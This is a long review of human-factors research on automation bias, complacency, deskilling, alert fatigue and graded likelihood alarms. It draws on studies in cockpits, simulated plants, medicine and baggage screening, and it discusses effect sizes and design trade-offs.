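Students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for following wrong instructions. But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done instead of an attitude that caused it.

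### When is it reasonable to miss a hazard?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency, because even an ideal observer would miss some. An ideal observer with several displays to watch checks each one according to how often it is likely to show something important, and so rarely checks a display covered by a reliable alarm. Catching a failure does not rule out complacency either, because someone who checks far too rarely may catch it by luck.

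A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a failure stays visible on a gauge for ten seconds, as in Skitka's simulation, and that 96 failures occur per hour, the rate in the cockpit experiment of Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey. The chance that a glance at a random moment catches a failure is the number of failures per second times ten seconds:

- With no alarm, it is 96 × 10 / 3,600, or about 27%.
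- With an alarm that catches 15 of every 16 failures, six unannounced failures remain per hour, and the chance falls to about 1.7%.
- With an alarm that misses one failure in 100 hours, it is about 1 in 36,000.

A glance is worth making if this chance, multiplied by the value of catching a failure, exceeds the value of the work that the glance interrupts. Catching a failure has to be worth about four times as much as that work with no alarm, and 36,000 times as much with the best alarm. If a glance takes one second, the second figure is equivalent to ten hours of work for each failure caught. An operator who never looks at the gauge would then miss every failure that the alarm misses, which could be sensible for a minor fault but terrible for a fire.

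In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey compared how much people checked with how much they should have. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The experimenters knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of these the participant looked at, even when the diagnosis was correct. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis were among the most complacent. This measure avoids the charge of circularity because it doesn't depend on a failure. But the standard is strict, since the calculation above implies that a rational person might not verify every diagnosis in full.

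Skitka did not measure checking, but her students seem to have given it up without any measurable benefit. If they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved. It did not differ significantly from that of students without the aid, and they found the work no easier. This makes it harder to defend their behavior as rational.

People can also miss hazards for reasons other than neglect. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The hazards that the software misses may also be the hardest ones for people to recognise. Skitka avoided this problem by choosing which events the aid would miss. In real work, if people catch few of the hazards that the system misses, that is poor evidence of complacency unless someone has also tested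 unaided people on the same cases.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

A system can do more than raise an alert. Medical software, for example, can draw attention to abnormal signs, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and administer a drug through a pump. Researchers call the extent to which a system takes on such work its degree of automation. Many expect a higher degree to help more while the automation works and to hurt more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

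In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea using a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them had published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, the three ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then correlated the two rankings. They measured the correlation with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

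| Outcome | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators report | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | −0.29 |

The ranking method left out effect sizes, because few of the experiments had reported them, and it counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. The result for breakdowns comes from nine experiments, five of which showed the expected harm.

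The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared systems that only provide information with systems that also recommend or take an action. Tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This would be important for alert design, because alerts can either just inform ("engine temperature high") or recommend an action ("shut down engine 2"). But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule.

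The breakdowns in the meta-analysis also differ from missed alerts. They forced operators to take over an automated task completely and do it by hand. Operators usually know when this has happened, but they receive no sign that anything is wrong when an alarm misses a hazard.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether such data could support design decisions for complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the trade-off by having licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling failures,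 and their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The software guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system. The crews had to handle a valve that would not close, but the software itself kept working. A good aid should help people deal with a stuck valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid stops working, suggests a wrong step or fails to report a problem.

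They also disputed the measure of situation awareness. Crews rated which readings were important, which they could do from general knowledge of the plant without knowing the current readings. The study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The crews also reported feeling more out of touch with the process when the software did more, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this too easily.

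The first objection is decisive for hazard alerts, because an experiment in which the aid keeps working measures only how people respond to a hazard with good support. It doesn't test whether they would have noticed a hazard that the aid missed. But this doesn't prove that experts suffer from the lumberjack effect, and the reply itself concludes that the evidence from complex simulations is ambiguous.

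Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had defined failure too narrowly. They reviewed three aviation incidents to show that automation can fail in ways that laboratory studies leave out. For instance, an automated function can work exactly as its designers intended but act on false data from a faulty sensor. An error in how a hazard detector interprets its data may cause a single miss, while a faulty sensor can make the detector miss every hazard of a certain kind until someone repairs the sensor. An operator who checks occasionally is much more likely to discover the faulty sensor, because there are many more missed hazards to find.

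Another weakness of laboratory studies is that they probably overestimate how well people detect a system's failures, because they usually include several failures in one session. People are often poor at detecting the first failure and improve afterwards, presumably because they have learned to expect more. The students in Skitka's study met 12 errors in little more than an hour, whereas a person who uses a nearly perfect system may work for months before meeting the first.

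### Do experienced doctors avoid these errors?

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023. The 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

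This experiment shows how people respond to bad advice, but not how often today's systems give it. It also does not establish that experience always protects against errors. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than less experienced ones. A possible reason is that experience helps people recognise a wrong suggestion, which is no help when the system gives no suggestion and they have stopped looking for hazards themselves.

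A newer concern is deskilling, the possibility that working with AI may make doctors worse when the AI is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark polyps during colonoscopy. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

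A decline of this size would be serious, because it would nearly equal the 8-percentage-point rise in detection that doctors achieved with such software in the randomised trials. Some of those trials may also exaggerate the benefit. If doctors have already become used to the software, the unaided examinations used for comparison may be worse than they once were.

But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, different patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations, and its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

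The researchers told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. This detail adds to the doubt, because chance alone would produce the same pattern. A centre with an unusually good three months will tend to fall back towards its normal level in the next three, with or without new software.

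If the decline is real, it may reflect changed habits more than lost ability. Each doctor had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, but it is long enough to get used to a mark appearing on the screen and to search less carefully without one. The distinction matters for prevention because a doctor could correct a habit faster than relearn a skill. Recordings of where doctors looked, with and without the software, could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

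*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed up the question with a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience. The trial looked for learning as well as deskilling, which is sensible because the software could plausibly cause both. A trainee who sees the software mark a flat polyp may learn to spot the next one unaided, while an expert has less to learn this way and already has more skill that could decline.

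### Practising with failures and returning to manual work

Warning people about complacency has limited effects. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the same simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In training, some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

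Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. Neither ordering students to verify nor the on-screen prompt helped significantly. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, but this was a weak test of teamwork because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

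Training, prompts and company did not reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. When the aid gives an instruction, people know when to check, but to catch an event that it has missed, they have to keep checking while nothing seems to be happening. A warning before the flight does not help them remember to do that.

Direct experience of failures seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all their participants that the diagnostic aid could fail, but let only half of them see it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail were less complacent and checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The aid in this experiment gave explicit diagnoses, and Skitka's results suggest that it may be harder to improve how people respond when an aid gives no alert.

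The effect may also wear off. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, complacency grows with every uneventful hour, so months of correct performance could outweigh a few failures seen in training. This is a reason to repeat the exercise, but a short experiment cannot show how often.

Another remedy is to hand the automated task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one from 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. All groups had been poor at detecting the automation's failures until then, but afterwards those who had taken over detected significantly more than those who had not. The results differed little between groups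 in which everyone took over and groups in which only the people who had been monitoring badly did.

Manual periods are more practical than varying a system's reliability, which also kept people alert in 1993 but would require making a good detector worse. However, people detect fewer hazards during these periods. An organisation could limit the number missed by running the system silently in the background and having it show people any hazards they overlooked, which would also provide the feedback that operators usually lack.

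The experiment measured vigilance within a single afternoon's work, and the Polish study gives reason for caution about longer periods. Doctors there still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the software arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. If the software did cause the decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

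## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

People often ignore alerts for the sensible reason that most of those they receive are false or irrelevant. The term "alert fatigue" covers this behaviour as well as overload and habituation. These three explanations lead to different predictions and remedies. Ray and Wilson (2026), who surveyed systematic reviews of alerts for doctors, note that the field lacks clear criteria for identifying alert fatigue.

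| Explanation | What should make people respond less | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: people give little weight to alerts that are usually false | A lower PPV, however few alerts there are | Fewer false alerts, or a quick way to check each one |
| Overload: people lack the time or attention to deal with every alert | More alerts or harder work at the same moment, even if the alerts are true | Fewer alerts or less other work |
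| Habituation: an alert loses its effect as people see it again and again | Repeated exposure to the same alert, even if it is true | A new appearance for the alert, or its retirement |

Misjudging why people ignore alerts can waste a lot of effort. A new colour or sound might get people to notice an alert they have grown used to, but it would not help if they ignore the alert because it is often false.

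### Why doctors override most drug-safety alerts

Much of the field evidence comes from software that checks prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, an unusual dose or a possible interaction with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study. Pharmacists or doctors who later reviewed the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, which may explain part of this range.

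The override rate is a poor guide to how often doctors wrongly override alerts. In one outpatient study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. On these figures, doctors wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 53% of all interaction alerts.

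Doctors can also override an alert and still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) makes a similar point about doctors who override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing. In these cases the alert worked, although the software recorded an override. However, some doctors may not do what they said they would.

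Other overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) looked at the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that measured harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

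### Discounting alerts that are usually false

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind this paper, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

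Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is less accurate than it seems. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and a person answers 75% of them, chosen at random. The person is right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases, whereas someone who answers every alarm is right in 75%. If only 25% of alarms are true, the most accurate policy is to ignore them all. Accuracy is the right goal only when a missed hazard and a needless response are equally harmful.

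Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can also give a false impression of matching. In their first experiment, 56 students controlled the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red light flagged containers as faulty with a PPV of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group, and students could not check whether it was right. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one. By the second half, students answered about 16% of alarms at the lowest PPV and nearly all at the two highest.

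These averages resemble matching, but most students (35 of 56) either answered at least 90% of their alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. Among those with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 answered some and three answered nearly all. Given the points on offer, ignoring alarms with a PPV of 10% or 30% was the best choice. The groups with a PPV of 50% or less also did more arithmetic. Students who answered only some alarms generally answered more than matching would predict, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that they were reluctant to ignore an alarm even when doing so would have earned them more points.

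The same experiment helps to separate the three explanations. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and the experimenters varied the PPV by changing how common faults were. This works out at about 42 alarms per 100 containers in the group with the lowest PPV and 73 in the group with the highest. The students who received the most alarms ignored the fewest, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Habituation should have reduced responses in every group, but students whose alarms had a high PPV were still answering almost every one at the end. The two halves together lasted only 26 minutes, though, so neither effect can be ruled out over months of work.

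In three further experiments, students could check an alarm against the raw data by taking time from their other work. They then ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. When the experimenters added another task, students began to ignore alarms again. Overload can therefore make people discount alerts more, because an alert with a low PPV is useful only to someone who has time to check it.

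*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies of people who used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. The meta-analysis distinguished people who checked the aid's output from those who followed it blindly. Blind compliance rose by 7.4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in PPV, and blind reliance rose by 8.9 points for the same increase in NPV. Checking fell by 5.2 points for every 10-point increase in PPV and by 9.0 points for the same increase in NPV. When people can check an alert, a low PPV makes them check more often, so a drop in blind compliance may be what a designer should want.

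On Schuler's fitted lines, people switch from mostly checking to mostly following at a PPV of about 70% for alerts and an NPV of about 60% for silences. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70% break-even point and concludes that people check when they should. The match may be a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon's figure is for reliability, which can be very different from PPV. Schuler's data on checking also come from only three articles for alerts and two for silences.

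### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether overload or habituation better explained alert fatigue among 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. According to their records, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and less than 1% of drug alerts.

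Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, so the problem seems to be the alerts within a visit rather than a busy schedule.

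Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months. If clinicians had become used to them, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Acceptance followed this pattern for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, and may have treated a new one like all the others from the first day. A 2012 study by Embi and Leonard did find a decline, with doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

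The evidence for overload is also weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a sign of overload because repeats usually contain no new information, but discounting would produce the same result. Cause and effect may also be reversed. If a reminder keeps appearing until somebody acts on it, clinicians who ignore reminders will see more reminders and more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which contradicts a simple overload account. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, could explain this.

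Baseman and colleagues avoided the problem of reversed cause and effect by running a randomised trial. They sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and found that each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. This is good evidence that volume matters, although forgetting a message is different from dismissing an alert. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a well-known review of drug alerts that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

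Hospitals that remove irrelevant alerts often report a lower override rate, but their staff may not have changed their behaviour. When a children's hospital removed such alerts, the override rate among its pharmacists fell from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had originally overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently. To find out whether people respond better, a hospital has to compare their responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

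That comparison would also show whether discounting can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who see many false alerts may come to override them automatically and overlook the true ones. People who are only discounting alerts should respond more once they notice that the alerts have improved, but people who override them out of habit may not notice. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some clinicians said that poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they didn't rely on the alerts. It would be hard to reach these clinicians with a better alert, even though they report little fatigue.

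### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) challenge this preference in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the technical report behind their 2007 paper. They use the experiment described earlier, which tested two 60%-reliable aids. One gave many false alarms but never missed a failure, and the other missed most failures but never gave a false alarm.

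In Meyer's analysis, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance. They did reduce compliance, as students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert from the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for a perfect aid. But while the aid was silent, they also did worse on a joystick task than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though this aid never missed anything. Misses reduced only reliance, and students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts in 0.37 seconds. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.04 with the aid prone to false alarms, 2.61 with the one prone to misses and 3.03 with no aid.

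Eye-tracking results are consistent with this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. When pilots were busy inspecting a target, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert if their aid was prone to false alarms, and 4 seconds if it was prone to misses. During quiet periods, pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms spent 11% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid but less than the 19% among pilots whose aid was prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms gave only three in the whole experiment, but pilots knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

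Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms affect reliance. People notice a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss, so false alarms may convince them that the aid is bad at everything. People may also check the gauge before an alert so they can judge it faster. Or the interruptions themselves may be the cause, since the aid prone to false alarms gave 72 alerts and the other only 8. In that case, the experiment would be evidence of overload as much as of distrust.

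A later attempt to replicate the asymmetry failed. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had people screen simulated baggage with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. Bartlett's thesis at Flinders University, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), includes the same experiment. It gives the aid's reliability as 95% and reports no evidence that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Both results could be right, because Dixon and colleagues' aids were wrong in 40% of trials instead of 5%, and false alarms may do more harm than misses only when there are many of them. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, however, flew better with the alert that gave more false alarms.

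The asymmetry may have less to do with false alarms than with how easily people stop trusting the system's silence. In a 2010 experiment that Schuler describes, Gérard and Manzey had to lower the PPV from 90% to 70% to reduce blind compliance by about 25%, while lowering the NPV from 98% to 93% had the same effect on blind reliance. Wrongly trusting a silence means missing a hazard, which usually seems worse than answering a false alarm, so any doubt about the system may reduce reliance before compliance.

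Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this idea by changing how serious the task seemed. Seventy-two students searched blurred images with the help of a cue and could give up two points for a second look. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. In the cancer version, students whose system often gave false alarms frequently rechecked both its alerts and its silences, which is consistent with the asymmetry. In the tissue version they rechecked much less. Even when alerts and silences were equally accurate, at 80%, students rechecked silences more often than alerts. These results fit a fear of missing something, but the statistical test for the full pattern was not significant, and Wiczorek and Meyer urge caution.

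The dispute matters less when hazards are rare. The low-threshold detector in the earlier worked example gives 4,995 false alarms and misses 5 hazards. Even if one false alarm damaged an operator's trust no more than one miss, false alarms would cause almost all of the damage. A higher threshold may therefore make operators more likely to respond to alerts, but the detector would miss more hazards.

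### False alarms that people can understand

Some false alarms do little harm to trust. In a 2007 driving-simulator study of collision warnings, Monica Lees and John Lee distinguished false alarms with no visible cause from unnecessary alarms, where drivers could see the cause but did not need the warning. A warning about a car already turning out of the way would be unnecessary, for example. Alarms with no visible cause reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms tended to increase them.

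Counting both unnecessary alarms and alarms with no visible cause as false gives the two systems the same positive predictive value (PPV), but drivers responded to the systems very differently. An unnecessary alarm still shows the driver that the system can detect other cars, whereas an alarm with no visible cause doesn't, and may make the driver doubt the next one.

People may understand an alert and still not act on it. Doctors who override an allergy or drug-interaction alert often know why it appeared, and one of the most common reasons they give for overriding it is that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. They may still trust the software to recognise a risky prescription, but they have already considered the risk it flagged.

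## Do confidence levels and explanations help people judge an alert?

When all alerts look alike, an operator without time to check them all has to pick some at random or ignore every one. A likelihood alarm shows how confident the system is, for example with red for a probable hazard and amber for a possible one. A system can also explain why it gave an alert. Neither change makes the detector more accurate, so any benefit depends on how people use the extra information.

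Confidence levels could help a lot when hazards are rare. Suppose the low-threshold detector in the earlier worked example also used the higher threshold from the same table, so that strong evidence set off a red alarm and weaker evidence an amber warning. Its 5,090 alerts would then divide into 158 alarms, of which 58 are true (a PPV of 37%), and 4,932 warnings, of which 37 are true (0.75%). A screener with time to examine 200 cases would find about 58 hazards by starting with the alarms, compared with about 4 if all the alerts looked the same. A screener with time for every alert would still find all 95 hazards that the detector flags.

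### Red alarms and amber warnings

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced likelihood alarms in 1988. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a "signal", and a coloured light or synthetic voice told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. But Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that only four people took part, and that the likelihood alarms were better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high.

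Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier, with its container checks and mental arithmetic. This time 30% of the containers were faulty. Half the participants had an ordinary red alarm. The other half had a system with the same lower threshold, which divided the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings. In each half, some participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty, and the others had only the alert.

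| Alert | Number per 100 containers | PPV | Answered, if checking was impossible | Checked, if checking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red alarm | 68 | 43% | 67% | 92% |
| Graded system: red alarm | 16 | 88% | 99% | 37% |
| Graded system: amber warning | 52 | 29% | 31% | 92% |

People used the extra information. Participants with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions when they could not check the alerts. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group checked fewer of the alerts most likely to be true. The graded group also did more arithmetic and trusted their system more.

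However, the cry-wolf effect shifted to the amber warnings, which covered half of all the faulty containers. Wiczorek and Manzey write that graded alerts reduced both misses and false alarms, but their response rates suggest that only false alarms fell. People who could not check had no way to tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so they would have repaired about 19 of the 30 faulty containers with either system. They would have made about 26 needless repairs with ordinary alarms and about 13 with graded ones.

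A second experiment supports this reading. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared the same two systems with a third, which split the amber warnings into amber (50% true) and yellow (18% true). The 44 students, who could not check the alerts, made the fewest wrong decisions with the most finely graded system and the most with ordinary alarms. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of misses did not differ significantly.

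Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless response. Participants in the experiments lost two points for either kind of error, so ignoring a warning that is true 29% of the time was the best choice. If a miss is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless response, people should answer every such warning, and a display that encourages them to ignore these warnings could do harm.

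### Would a higher threshold do the same job?

Students with the most finely graded system answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and one of 34 yellow ones. They seemed to reduce the four levels to two, treating yellow like green. If so, an ordinary alarm with its threshold set between yellow and amber should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey added such an alarm to the comparison in *Do we really need more stages?*. It had a PPV of 69% and, by design, missed roughly a quarter of the faulty containers, whereas the other three systems missed about one in 30. Yet people using it missed fewer faulty containers than any other group and had the highest d′. They all responded to every alarm and took no action when it was silent, so the only errors were the system's own. People with the low-threshold alarm ignored so many alerts that they missed more faulty containers than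 the higher-threshold alarm did by itself. The four-level system came second and was significantly better than the low-threshold alarm on d′, but the three-level system was not.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a designer can reduce misses by making a detector less sensitive to weak evidence. It applies to people who have other work and no means of checking an alert. If they could check, the low-threshold alarm would probably have done much better, as it did in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers will build a system that misses more hazards, since they could be liable for the misses. They suggest four levels as a compromise, because the system still reports weak evidence but people mostly act on the stronger alerts.

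Graded alerts have failed to help in some other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one in their cockpit experiments, but their levels reflected the predicted distance between aircraft, which is not quite the same as the system's confidence. In a later study, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking an alert more burdensome, and the advantage of graded alerts over ordinary ones disappeared. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because knowing which alerts to check should matter more when checking is burdensome.

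### Telling people how often alerts are true

A simpler measure is to leave the alerts unchanged and tell people in advance how accurate they are. Schuler, whose meta-analysis covered how people respond to imperfect aids, also studied this in a simulated drone mission. Students did a tracking task while an aid judged whether camera images contained a threat. The students could accept the aid's judgement or take time away from tracking to look at the images themselves.

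Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues with 60 students. Some learned the aid's overall reliability, some its hit and correct-rejection rates, and some its predictive values, meaning how often its alerts and its silences were right. In one condition the aid was 74% reliable overall, but its alerts were right 54% of the time and its silences 92% of the time. By the second half, students who knew the predictive values accepted 85% of silences without checking, compared with 49% of those who knew the reliability and 36% of those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. All three groups still checked most alerts. The students who knew the predictive values also had the highest total scores, mainly because they spent their time better on the tracking task. Botzer and colleagues' students also chose better thresholds when they saw predictive values.

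Schuler then ran an experiment with 78 students to test whether such information is better than none. The aid had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. One group received no figures, another received the predictive values as percentages, and a third received them as frequencies, a format that helps people reason about probabilities in other tasks. Students who received figures settled into a pattern slightly sooner, but their total scores were not significantly higher. In the last quarter, students averaged 276 points without figures, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies.

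The frequency format led some students to accept the aid's silences without checking. By the end, 10 of the 26 who received it did so consistently, compared with five in the percentage group and four in the group without figures. This was risky because a threat was present during a quarter of the silences. Accuracy during silences did not differ significantly between the groups, so the format had no clear effect on detection.

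The figures probably made so little difference because students got feedback after each trial, so those without figures could learn the aid's accuracy for themselves. Operators who rarely find out whether an alert was true might benefit more from the figures. The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because Schuler took the group without figures from an earlier experiment instead of recruiting it alongside the other two.

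### Graded alerts in baggage screening

Zhou's subway experiment gave the opposite result to the chemical plant studies. Each participant used a simple aid that displayed "Danger" or "Safe" and a graded aid that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images that were harder to judge. Different groups had aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The table shows how the 90% aid sorted 100 images.

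| Message | Images with a forbidden item | Harmless images | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

With simple alerts, people did better than the aid alone, exceeding its d′ by about 70% with the least accurate aid, 41% with the middle one and 11% with the best. The group with the 90% aid did significantly worse with graded alerts than with simple ones, reaching a d′ of 1.87 with graded alerts, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. The other groups' performance did not differ significantly between the two formats.

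The graded messages contain all the information in the simple ones, so a participant who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have matched the aid's d′ of 2.56. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion without adding much useful information, but only 16 of the 100 images carried one. Someone who copied the aid on the other 84 and guessed at random on those 16 would have had a d′ of about 2.4. To average 1.87, participants must also have made many mistakes on images that the aid was confident about. Perhaps the ambiguous messages made them doubt the clear ones, or perhaps one or two people did very badly.

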